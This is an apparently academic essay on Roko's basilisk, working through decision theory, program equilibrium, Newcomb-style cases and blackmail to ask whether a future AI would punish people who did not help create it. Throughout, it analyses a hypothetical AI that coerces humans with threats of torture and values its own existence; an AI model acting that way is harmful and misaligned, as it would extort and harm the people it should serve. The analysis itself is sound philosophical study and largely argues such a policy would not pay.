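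But Gauthier's firm adopted its policy before its competitors set their prices. His 1984 and 1994 views both concern commitments an agent has actually made. Roko's agent made none before the donors chose, so neither view gives it a reason to do anything except what is best from then on. The argument therefore depends on a theory, such as updateless decision theory, under which an agent should act on commitments it would have made but didn't.

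In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh uses Gauthier's own standard, by which the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we followed it. He finds problems with both of Gauthier's theories and proposes another that he thinks does better.

### Whether a benevolent agent would punish

Each of these theories takes the agent's utility function as given and specifies how to act on it, so whether punishment is worthwhile depends partly on the agent's values. If the agent is benevolent, $C$ includes the suffering of the people it punishes, and that suffering is probably by far the largest part of $C$.

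With $B$ at 100 and $h_0$ at 0.1, punishing is worthwhile at $h_1 = 0.5$ only if $C$ is below 80, and at $h_1 = 0.11$ only if $C$ is below about 1.1. An agent that didn't care about people could make the punishment more frightening without raising $C$ much. A benevolent agent can't, because a worse punishment also raises $C$.

For the threat to work at Roko's figure of a 1 in 500 chance of coming to harm, the punishment would have to be more than 500 times as bad for the donor as losing the money. Suppose that a benevolent agent gives this harm full weight and ignores every other cost. If the threat raises the chance of help from 0.1 to 0.5, the help must be worth more than 625 times what it costs the donor for punishing to do more good than harm.

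A utilitarian might think this condition is easy to meet. More than 150,000 people die each day, which is over a hundred a minute. If the agent could have saved them all, a donor who brought it into existence one minute sooner would have saved about a hundred lives. Roko's remark about utilitarian injustice is based on this kind of calculation, which assumes that a donation makes that much difference and that the threat changes what donors do.

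Whether the agent would punish also depends on which kind of utilitarian it is. An act-utilitarian always does whatever will produce the most good from that point on. Once a donor has refused, punishing her adds suffering and saves nobody, so an act-utilitarian wouldn't do it. Kavka noticed that deterrence gives such a person a duty to form an intention that a rational utilitarian can't form. The agent would punish as Roko described only if it judged policies by how much good they do and then followed the best policy even when doing so causes harm.

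Kavka's argument wouldn't justify that policy, although he defended some intentions to do terrible things. He assumed only that people should do what is most useful when a great deal of harm is at stake, others would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the risk of doing something inherently evil is at most small. A donor who keeps some of her income is not attacking anyone, and most of the people who die each day are not victims of injustice. The risk is also not small if the agent expects to torture half of its targets.

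Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a more direct moral objection to nuclear deterrence. On this view, no truly moral agent who understood what retaliation involves could be willing to carry it out, because it inflicts great harm for no useful purpose once deterrence has failed. If that is right, a good agent wouldn't have a policy of punishing refusers, even if the policy would do more good than harm.

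Yudkowsky also denied that the agent Roko described would be benevolent. He argued that torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values, so an agent that used them shouldn't be called friendly. Someone could accept this claim about values and still think Roko was right about the decision theory. The claim isn't obviously true of punishment in general, since most people accept prisons partly because they deter crime, but very few people would approve of torturing someone for giving too little to charity.

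Roko and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what coherent extrapolated volition would lead an agent to do. Roko thought the punishment unjust. If most people would agree with him after thinking it over, an agent following their extrapolated volition would have a strong reason not to punish anyone this way. Their judgment would not restrain an agent whose designers had told it only to maximize total happiness.

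## What each side must know about the other

Premise 3 is that people's choices depend on what the later agent would really do. Without this dependence, the agent has no reason to punish them, whatever it values and however much they fear it. Similarly, a householder can put up a "Beware of the dog" sign without owning a dog. If the sign alone keeps burglars away, the householder has no reason to buy a dog, but there is a reason if burglars listen for barking.

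Suppose a target is 90% likely to help if she concludes that the agent would punish her for refusing, and 10% likely if she concludes that it wouldn't. Let $q$ be the chance that her conclusion is right, whichever policy the agent has. If $q$ is 0.5, she is guessing, so she is 50% likely to help under either policy. If her help is worth 100 to the agent and punishing her reduces its payoff by 10, its expected payoff is 50 if it doesn't punish refusers and 45 if it does. The agent therefore does better by not punishing, even though she is five times as likely to help as she would be if she had concluded that it wouldn't punish her.

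Using the condition from the last section, punishing pays only if $q$ is above these values:

| Cost of each punishment to the agent | How often she must be right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.03% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 71% |

If the agent loses almost nothing by punishing, the target needs to predict its behavior only slightly better than chance. Premise 3 therefore requires her to have some real insight into what the agent would do, but she doesn't have to be good at forecasting it.

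### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's 2014 argument that nobody on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed in this way, even on purpose, goes roughly as follows.

1. Punishing people uses up resources. The agent would most like people to believe that it will punish them, and then not do it.
2. A player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma faces the same temptation. Her best outcome is for the other player to cooperate in the belief that she will return the favour, and then to defect.
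3. To cooperate safely, the other player must know her well enough to rule this out. In the same way, the target must be able to tell an agent that would really punish her from one that is only pretending.
4. Two artificial agents might manage this if they knew enough about each other and badly wanted to cooperate. A human probably couldn't, and has no reason to try, because success would only give the agent a motive to carry out its threat.

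Pretending is especially easy for Roko's agent because people came to believe in the threat before the agent existed, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone. It only has to accept whatever help their fear produced and then punish nobody.

The first three steps are convincing, but Yudkowsky didn't say how much knowledge would be enough. He also said there were other obstacles, which he wouldn't describe in case somebody found a way around them, so nobody else can assess them. Game theorists have worked out what knowledge is enough in a simpler setting, where the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

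### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

One such program, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player she exploits gets −1. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the switcher gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

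CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It uses Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit it as long as the axioms prove only true statements.

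What two FairBots do when they meet is less obvious, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a system like Peano Arithmetic can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" for some statement $S$, it can prove $S$ itself. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does, and write $\Box$ for "there is a proof that".

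1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof that the first will, so $\Box A \rightarrow B$. Likewise, $\Box B \rightarrow A$.
2. So if $A$ and $B$ are both provable, both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" can get a proof of each.
4. Therefore $\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)$.
5. Peano Arithmetic can prove line 4 from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $A\wedge B$. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

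The argument works even if the two programs have different source code or are written in different programming languages. It also works if they search only for proofs up to some length, as long as that limit is high enough.

Barasz and colleagues consider it wasteful that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. They compare that program to a cold virus that could mutate and make you much sicker but almost certainly won't, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return. They add that it would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly.

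The improved program, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To check this for FairBot, it must prove that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses an extra axiom.

The difficulty returns when programs have a limit on proof length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found two pairs among their eight main programs whose outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. So a program may have its opponent's entire code and still be unable to work out in time what the opponent will do.

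### Whether such programs can extort

Tennenholtz's main theorem shows that some program equilibrium produces any given outcome, cooperative or not, that gives each player at least what she could secure if the other did everything possible to hurt her. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains that the programs achieve this by switching to a punishment when their texts don't match. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a similar result for players who have private information, again with a punishment for anyone who deviates.

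These results do allow threats. In the earlier example, Alice could leave Bob \$1,000, being punished would be as bad for her as losing \$10,000, and punishing her would cost Bob \$100. Alice can't keep her loss below \$10,000 if Bob punishes her, so the theorem covers any outcome that costs her less. It would still apply if Bob demanded \$9,999. Bob can submit a program that punishes Alice unless her program is the one that pays. If she submits that one, neither gains by switching programs.

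The theorem also covers the outcome where Alice keeps her money and Bob leaves her alone. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pair of definite moves that is an equilibrium of the original game remains one when programs that can read each other play it. In the original game, Alice does better by keeping her money whatever Bob does, and Bob does better by not punishing her whatever she does, so this outcome is an equilibrium and remains one. The theorem therefore shows that extortion is possible between such programs, but it doesn't show that extortion will happen.

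The theorem also assumes that Bob's program will carry out a punishment that costs him money. He can't stop the program once he has submitted it. Premise 4 of Roko's argument has to establish that the punisher will follow through at a loss, so these results can't be used to support that premise.

Duclaux and colleagues then consider programs that get only partial information about each other. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she submits, she could replace it with one that looks the same to her opponent but makes any move she likes. If both players can do this, the definite outcomes that remain stable are exactly those that are stable in the original game, so Alice keeps her money and Bob leaves her alone.

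This makes Yudkowsky's point about pretending precise, but it doesn't quite fit Roko's case. Roko's agent could presumably find out whether someone had given money, so only the agent can deviate undetected. An equilibrium in which Alice always pays, and Bob would punish her if she didn't, can then survive because Bob never has to act on his threat and a pretender would do exactly as well. If there is any chance that Alice will refuse, a pretender does better, because Alice treats the two alike and only the real punisher pays the \$100. Roko expected the threat to fail often.

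The same paper includes simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which more successful programs become more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every population sampled from the main set of eight ended up cooperating. When they had only partial information about each other, cooperation generally increased with the amount they had, except in narrow ranges where they had very little. The simulations didn't include threats like Bob's, but they suggest that effects of this kind weaken when the programs have less information about each other.

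Duclaux and colleagues also note that testing a program on a few inputs doesn't show what it will do on others. Roko's donors couldn't run even one test. Barasz and colleagues say their results have no direct implications for people, whose ability to read each other is only slightly like a program's access to another program's code.

### Knowing only the decision rule

Some LessWrong users have argued that the target doesn't need to simulate a vastly superior mind, which no human could do. Most of what goes on in such a mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people. On their view, the only relevant part is Roko's argument, which a human can follow, and if the argument is sound, the agent will accept it too.

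Prediction doesn't always require simulation. To tell whether 678 × 987 is 669,186 or 669,168, you only need to multiply the last digits, 8 and 7, to see that the answer ends in 6. Similarly, FairBot only needs to prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, however long the opponent's code is.

Proof can also succeed where simulation might never finish. Two programs that each try to simulate the other may run forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a remedy in which each program has a small chance of choosing without simulating. If that chance is 1%, the chain runs to about 100 levels on average. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

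The multiplication shortcut works because the other digits can't affect the last one. To use a similar shortcut, the target would have to know that nothing else in the agent's reasoning could change its answer about punishment. But that answer depends on whether the agent treats refusals as fixed, what it would lose by punishing, how much it cares about the people it would punish, and how likely they are to give in. So the target can't tell which policy is best just from knowing that the agent follows the best one.

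Whether the agent benefits from punishing a person who didn't help create it also depends on how well she can predict what it would do. Punishing her may benefit the agent if she can predict this, but not if she can't, and an agent that knows she can't won't punish her. Both cases are consistent with the agent's decision rule, so she can't tell from the rule alone which one she is in.

FairBots also face a circular problem, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem resolves this because each FairBot's code makes it cooperate as soon as it finds that proof. A donor has no such code, so she would have to adopt a rule of paying whenever she found a proof that the agent would punish her. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to that trouble.

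A defender can make the weaker claim that the target has a little insight into the agent, since being right 50.03% of the time may be enough. This claim is harder to dismiss, and Yudkowsky's statement that literally nobody knows enough may be too strong for an agent that loses almost nothing by punishing people. But even a little insight has to come from reasoning that the target shares with the agent. Someone persuaded by Roko's post might be right about the agent, but her choice depends on the agent's policy only if the reasoning that persuaded her would have reached a different conclusion had the agent's policy been different. Nobody has shown that it would.

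### Agents with opposite demands

LessWrong users have pointed out that the target could face two possible agents, each wanting to exist instead of the other. The second might punish her for helping the first. Barasz and colleagues make the related point that programs can reward or punish each other for any feature of their code. For every program that punishes people who refuse, someone could write another that punishes people who give in.

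Let $p_A$ be the amount by which giving lowers her chance of punishment by agents that want her help, and $p_B$ the amount by which it raises her chance of punishment by their rivals. If both punishments do her the same harm $H$, and giving costs her $c$, she gains from giving only when

$$(p_A-p_B)H>c$$

If $p_A$ is Roko's 1 in 500 and $p_B$ is zero, the harm from punishment must be more than 500 times the cost of giving to justify giving. If $p_B$ is 1 in 600, the harm must be more than 3,000 times the cost. If $p_B$ is larger than $p_A$, she shouldn't give, however bad the punishment is.

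Defenders of Roko's argument reply that the two kinds of agent aren't equally likely. Almost any agent with a goal would want to exist so that it could pursue that goal, whereas punishing people for helping a rival is a more specialised behaviour. They also say that far more people have heard of an agent that punishes refusers. Barasz and colleagues give the first reply some support, because they wouldn't expect to encounter their own examples of perversely punishing programs in practice.

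The second reply is weaker, because an idea's fame among humans is little evidence about which agents will exist. Even if almost every possible agent wants to exist, they don't all want the same thing from the donor, since money that makes one more likely to exist may make another less likely to. The rivals might agree among themselves to punish anyone who helped none of them, but the donor would also have to know about that agreement.

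The opposing threats may not cancel exactly, so the donor has to estimate the difference between two probabilities with hardly any evidence about either. Rival threats also weaken each agent's reason to punish, because the more threats she weighs, the less her choice depends on any one agent's policy.

### A tiny chance of a vast punishment

A defender may say that the exact probabilities don't matter, because the punishment could be so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of giving. At odds of one in a trillion, the punishment would have to be more than a trillion times as bad as losing the money, and someone can always imagine a worse one.

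Yudkowsky had described a problem of this kind in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts the promise, so the mugger keeps raising the sum until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Anyone who reasons like this will give money to whoever makes the largest claim.

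One remedy is to give less credence to larger claims. If a punishment ten times worse is at least ten times less likely, the expected harm never grows. Another is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be more than a million times as bad for the donor as losing the money, a chance of less than one in a million is never a reason to pay. Philosophers disagree about both remedies.

Some LessWrong users object that Roko's agent isn't much like Pascal's mugger. Many people expect someone to build a very powerful artificial agent, so the chance that one will exist isn't negligible, unlike the chance that the mugger is telling the truth. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses Roko's argument just by comparing it to Pascal's mugging. But even if a powerful agent is likely to exist, it doesn't follow that it would probably punish people who refused to help create it, or that giving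 money would make them safer.

An appeal to tiny probabilities also undermines premise 3. Someone who helps create the agent because she can't rule out a vast punishment will help regardless of the agent's real policy, so the agent gains nothing by punishing anyone.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program, and they use this symmetry to show that the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff. A donor who pays unless she can prove that the agent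 won't punish her is in much the same position as CupodBot, since the agent can take her money even if it was never willing to punish her.

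## Choices on which the agent's own creation depends

Even if donors could forecast the agent's policy perfectly, a threat would be useless to the agent unless their help gave it something it wanted. Premise 2 is that their help would, because the agent's goals are better served if it is created sooner or with greater certainty. But an agent deciding whether to punish anyone already exists, so it is unclear how it could have a reason to do something just because nobody would have created it otherwise.

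### What the agent would gain

Donors might make the agent more likely to exist, which matters if it values its own existence. They might make it exist sooner. Or they might advance its goals, such as saving lives, whether or not it cares about existing.

These benefits don't always go together. An agent that wants to prevent deaths can prevent more of them by existing sooner, but one that only wants a certain theorem to be proved at some point gains little from this. An agent with very unusual goals has to exist for them to be achieved, because hardly anyone else will pursue them. A benevolent agent is easier to replace, because another benevolent agent could save the same people.

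Roko's argument requires only that a donation serve the agent's goals. His agent would punish people for humanity's sake, and existing sooner would matter to it only as a way of saving more people. It would therefore have the same motive even if it didn't care about its own existence. The donor's money must still have made a difference, because if an equally good agent would have arrived just as soon without it, her donation did nothing for the agent's goals.

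### Schwarz's father and son

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that he wouldn't exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children.

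Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose the man values a happy life without children at 100, a miserable life with them at 40, and never existing at 0. Let $f$ be the chance that his father followed the theory, and assume that his father would have had him if he followed any other theory. If the theory recommends having children, the man gets 40. If it recommends not having them, he gets 100 only if his father followed another theory, so his expected value is $100(1-f)$. The theory therefore recommends having children when $f$ is above 0.6. A causal theorist takes his existence as given, compares 100 with 40 and stays childless.

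Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to judge a theory partly by the situations its followers end up in, if their own dispositions lead them there. An engineer building an agent to do well over its whole lifetime would consider such effects. But the son's disposition had no effect on his father. Functional decision theory still takes the father's choice into account, because it evaluates an act by supposing that the theory recommends it to everyone who faces that problem. As a result, Schwarz says, its followers have much worse lives in this case than causal theorists do.

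A reader objected in 2019 that the case is impossible. The father would have chosen misery only if his own existence had depended on the same choice, and the same is true of the grandfather. Eventually there must be an ancestor who lacked this reason and had no children, so none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz answered that he hadn't meant the case to be deterministic, and later stressed that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This seems enough to stop the regress, since the earliest of these ancestors could have been wrong about his own father.

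A more common reply is that the comparison is unfair. In Schwarz's case the father follows functional decision theory whatever his son does, so a son who follows causal decision theory benefits from his father's sacrifice without making one himself. The causal program that exploited two timeless programs did well for a similar reason. In *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the LessWrong user Heighn changes the case so that father and son always follow the same theory. Functional theorists then have children and live, while causal theorists don't have children and so don't exist. With the figures above, and a father who is certain to follow the same theory as his son, functional theorists get 40 and causal theorists get 0.

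Heighn's opponent, omnizoid, answers in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that being rational won't always benefit people if someone rigs the world against the rational. Heighn compares how families do under each theory. Schwarz would instead compare the results people get in many different problems, no matter how they came to face them, and by that test the son should choose the happy life. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

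The case also depends on how closely the father's problem has to match the son's. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, each node belongs to one exact set of inputs, so a real father and son, who would have different beliefs, would have different nodes. Schwarz asks whether you can hold the theory's answers to other problems fixed when you suppose that it answers one problem differently. If you can't, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because a different act would be useful in a different problem. If you can, the case works only for a father and son whose reasoning is far more alike than any real pair's.

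Roko's agent is in a different position from the son, because the humans who build or fund it aren't running its computation. Its decision about punishment can be linked to their decisions about money and design only if they forecast what it will decide.

### Agents made because of a forecast

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a case where only the maker's prediction links an agent's choice to its creation. You may take one or both of two boxes, and you know that each holds \$100. A trustworthy being then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. He had many blueprints for human embryos and used only those he expected to grow into people who would take just one box in this situation. He is very good at predicting this but not perfect.

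Many commenters on the forum said they would take both boxes, because they already existed and nothing they did now could change that. Others said the case is like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with your existence in place of the million. On their view, anyone who would leave the \$1,000 behind in that problem should also leave the \$100 behind in this case.

A timeless agent could take either one box or both, as with the hitchhiker who has reached the city. The agent takes both boxes if she treats her existence as given, and only one if she recalculates whether Prometheus would have created her.

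An updateless agent also counts the worlds where Prometheus never used her blueprint. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time and she values existing at \$1,000,000. She takes one box, because that policy is worth 0.99 × \$1,000,100 = \$990,099, while a policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × \$1,000,200 = \$10,002.

One commenter tried to apply updateless decision theory and got the opposite answer. He reasoned that people whom Prometheus never created don't face the choice, so only those who exist should count, and all of them do better with \$200. He then noticed that the same reasoning seemed to lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His mistake was to treat the set of worlds that contain the agent as fixed, when it depends on the agent's policy.

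The updateless answer doesn't require the agent to care about existing. Suppose she values only famine relief and would give all the money from the boxes to a famine charity. The charity can then expect 0.99 × \$100 = \$99 if her policy is to take one box and 0.01 × \$200 = \$2 if her policy is to take both. But suppose that whenever Prometheus rejects her blueprint, he creates somebody else who takes one box and gives the \$100 to the same charity. The charity then gets \$100 if her policy is to take one box, whether or not he creates her. If her policy is to take both, it can expect 0.01 × \$200 + 0.99 × \$100 = \$101. She should now take both boxes because she is replaceable, as Roko's benevolent agent might be.

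Another commenter, Aris Katsaris, proposed a less comfortable case in which Prometheus had created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Someone also asked about parents who had a child because they were 99.9% sure that he would become a jihadist. An updateless agent needn't always do what her maker expected, since she weighs the better chance of having existed against what the act would do to her and to others. But if she valued existing enough, she would do some terrible things, and many people will consider that a good reason to reject the theory.

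HonoreDB was mainly concerned with evolution. Your ancestors all had children, so a theory on which you should take one box might also seem to imply that you should have as many children as possible, even by cheating or murder. HonoreDB asked readers to refute this, and they did, fairly convincingly. Evolution doesn't model you or run anything like your reasoning, so having no children wouldn't make you any less likely to have been born. Another reader compared the case to the hypothetical gene that causes both smoking and cancer. A third said there might be a weak link if your ancestors had chosen for the same simple reasons as you, but thought this rare, because human minds are complicated and you are considering arguments your ancestors never heard.

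The creation of Roko's agent doesn't depend on its policy about punishment if its makers chose its design because it performed well on tests unrelated to punishment, and its donors never predicted what it would do to people who refused to help. Even an updateless agent would then have no reason to punish.

A defender of the theory can still answer the complaint that the agent already exists. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares agrees that he, as a whole person, can't control the past. But he thinks his way of deciding can run in more than one place and control what follows in each. A predictor who had no idea what you would draw might easily foresee whether you would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that problem is so simple. Whether an agent would punish people who didn't help create it is a much more complicated problem.

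### Makers who can refuse

HonoreDB noticed that an argument like this might give an artificial agent a reason to do what its creators intended. If an agent should act as its makers expected when they decided to create it, and they would create only an agent that doesn't torture donors, then it has a reason not to torture donors.

The agent can't dismiss this reason by pointing out that its makers have already built it. If it treats its creation as settled, the donors' help is settled too, and it gains nothing by punishing those who refused. If it sets aside its own existence to count the extra help, it must also count the chance that its makers would have refused to build it.

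Let $m_0$ be the chance that the makers get far enough to build the agent if its policy is to leave everyone alone, and $m_1$ the chance if its policy is to punish people who refuse to help. The threat is supposed to bring in help, so $m_1$ is higher. Let $v$ be the chance that makers who get that far recognise a punisher and refuse to build it. The policy of punishing then makes the agent less likely to exist when

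$$m_1(1-v)<m_0$$

The makers' refusal outweighs the extra help when $v$ is above $1-m_0/m_1$. The act of punishing also leaves the agent worse off, so punishing can be the worse policy even when $v$ is below this threshold.

Suppose that the threat raises the chance that the makers get far enough to build the agent from 50% to 55%. Being built is worth 100 to the agent, and it expects to lose 5 by punishing those who refused to help. If its policy were to leave everyone alone, its expected payoff would be 50.

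| Chance that the makers refuse to build a punisher | Chance that they build it | Its expected payoff | Does punishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 52.3 | Yes |
| 2% | 53.9% | 51.2 | Yes |
| 5% | 52.3% | 49.6 | No |
| 20% | 44% | 41.8 | No |

Punishing stops being worthwhile once the makers are more than about 4.3% likely to refuse. Above 9.1%, it also makes the agent less likely to exist. A more effective threat that raised the chance of getting far enough by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%, would still make the agent more likely to exist as long as the makers were less than 80% likely to refuse.

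These figures assume that the agent gets nothing if its makers refuse to build it. That assumption fits an agent that wants to exist or has unusual goals. A benevolent agent may lose very little if the makers instead build a similar agent that doesn't punish anyone, since that agent would save almost as many people. Donors who expect the makers to reject an agent that punishes also have less to fear from the threat, and so less reason to give. If the donors know that the makers will reject such an agent, the threat brings in no help.

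The makers will probably also know more about the agent than the donors do, because they will have its design. They may not understand it fully, but if donors can predict the agent's behavior well enough to make premise 3 true, the makers can probably predict it well enough to refuse to build the agent.

Some makers might not want to refuse to build a punisher, either because they approve of punishing people who didn't help or because they fear what it would do to them if someone else built it. If five teams are each 90% likely to refuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only 59%. However, Roko imagined a single agent in charge, so if the first team to succeed builds that agent, only that team's choice matters.

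Makers can avoid building an agent that punishes without foreseeing its every decision, because they can choose how it reasons and what it cares about. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others. Once such an agent existed, it would have no reason to punish people merely for having refused to help create it.

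## Whether the threatened person should give in

The people who build an agent can refuse to build one that punishes, but a donor can only refuse to give money. According to premise 5 of Roko's argument, she does best to give. That premise rests on an inequality that compares what giving would cost her with the punishment she risks by refusing. But that risk may be smaller if she is the sort of person who won't give in, because a threatener has little reason to threaten her.

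### A letter that only payers receive

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theories on a case called mechanical blackmail, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her \$1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them \$1,000,000, and the blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay, and she predicts perfectly. The agent is now reading a letter sent by the program.

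A causal theorist pays, because the program is already running and \$1,000 is much less than \$1,000,000. An evidential theorist pays too, since losing \$1,000 is better news than losing a million. Before the blackmailer made her prediction, either would have paid up to \$1,000 for a contract binding them to refuse, because she would then have left them alone.

The functional agent refuses, even with the letter in her hand. She chooses the output of her reasoning for the case where she receives a letter, and compares two settings:

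- If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and the agent loses \$1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and never starts it, and the agent loses nothing.

A follower of the successor to Yudkowsky's theory refuses because a perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who would refuse. She doesn't expect her refusal to stop a program that is already running. A timeless agent who takes the letter as a settled fact would give in, for the same reason that she might cheat the driver once she had reached the city. In this case, followers of the two older theories give in and followers of the successor don't, so Auerbach's suggestion in Slate that followers of Yudkowsky's theory are the ones in danger is nearly backwards.

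An evidential theorist will also hand over money when the person asking for it can't harm her. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause \$1,000,000 in damage. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay \$1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. For anyone who gets the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites, so the evidential theorist pays. The causal theorist and the functional agent both refuse, because paying has no effect on termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, people who would pay lose \$100,900 on average and people who wouldn't lose \$100,000.

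### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

A person who refuses to pay loses nothing if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor. If she can make mistakes, she will sometimes start the program against someone who won't pay, and both of them will lose a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer always blackmails people who would pay, and also blackmails 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs \$900 on average and a policy of paying costs \$1,000, so the functional agent still refuses. If she receives a letter, she refuses even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she will lose \$1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but they presumably meant 0.11%, because refusing would cost only \$110 on average at the first rate and \$1,100 at the second.

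The blackmailer might also miss some of the people who would pay. Let $e$ be her chance of error in either direction, so that she targets refusers with probability $e$ and payers with probability $1-e$. Let $d$ be the sum she demands and $H$ the harm she threatens. Refusing is the better policy when

$$eH<(1-e)d$$

which rearranges to $e<d/(H+d)$. With a demand of \$1,000 and a threatened loss of \$1,000,000, the limit is just under 0.001. The smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer has to be before refusing is worthwhile:

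| Demand, with \$1,000,000 at stake | Refusing is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|
| \$1 | One time in a million |
| \$1,000 | 0.1% of the time |
| \$100,000 | 9.1% of the time |
| \$500,000 | 33.3% of the time |

In the \$1,000 case, refusing costs a thousand times as much as paying once the letter comes, so refusing is better only if being a refuser makes the letter more than a thousand times less likely. If the blackmailer is wrong 1% of the time, refusers lose \$10,000 on average and payers lose \$990.

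Few human blackmailers could judge a stranger with 99.9% accuracy. So under functional decision theory, people needn't refuse every demand, and in a one-off case they should often pay a small sum to avoid a disaster. Real victims have another reason to refuse under any of the theories, because a blackmailer who has been paid once may come back.

### Answering offers and ignoring threats

Yudkowsky distinguished threats from offers in August 2009, in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He wrote that you don't want to respond to most threats, because that gives your opponent a reason to make them, and that you want to respond only to offers you would like your opponent to have a reason to make. You would therefore accept an offer to trade silver for your gold at a rate that suits you both. But you would refuse to pay a ransom even if your opponent had arranged for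 the universe to be destroyed, killing you both, unless you paid.

He argued that an opponent can't show you should give in just by showing what it will do if you don't. "If I do X, they'll do Y" isn't a reason to be an agent that does X, because the opponent might have planned something else if you had chosen to respond differently. He limited this claim to "most" threats, though, and called the issues scary.

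In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which you take part in all mutually beneficial deals and ignore all attempts at blackmail. He thought a friendly artificial agent should handle any deals worth making, and should probably also cancel out whatever a real blackmailer hoped to gain. He admitted that proving the equilibrium claim would require a more developed version of his theory.

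In an equilibrium, neither side would do better by changing only its own policy. The claim is easy to check in a simple version of mechanical blackmail where each side picks a permanent policy and a threatener always carries out her threat. Each pair of payoffs lists the target's first.

| | Threatens | Leaves the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Target would give in | −\$1,000, \$1,000 | \$0, \$0 |
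| Target would refuse | −\$1,000,000, −\$1,000,000 | \$0, \$0 |

Yudkowsky's equilibrium is the bottom right cell, because the threatener would lose a million by threatening and the target can't improve on zero. But the top left cell is also an equilibrium. A target who faces someone certain to carry out the threat does better to pay, and the threatener has no reason to give up her \$1,000.

Yudkowsky's equilibrium is also the more fragile of the two. If nobody threatens the target, she gains nothing from a policy of refusing, and if she thinks there is any fixed chance of a threat, she does better with a policy of giving in. Yudkowsky would say that the chance isn't fixed, because it depends on what she would do. That reply is reasonable if the threatener is responding to her policy, but poor if she is responding to the threatener's. So his equilibrium exists, but showing that the two sides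 would reach it requires a further argument about whose policy comes logically first.

### What makes a plan a threat

A rule of ignoring threats and accepting offers is useful only to someone who can tell them apart. A threat leaves the target worse off and an offer leaves her better off, but this distinction depends on the baseline used for comparison.

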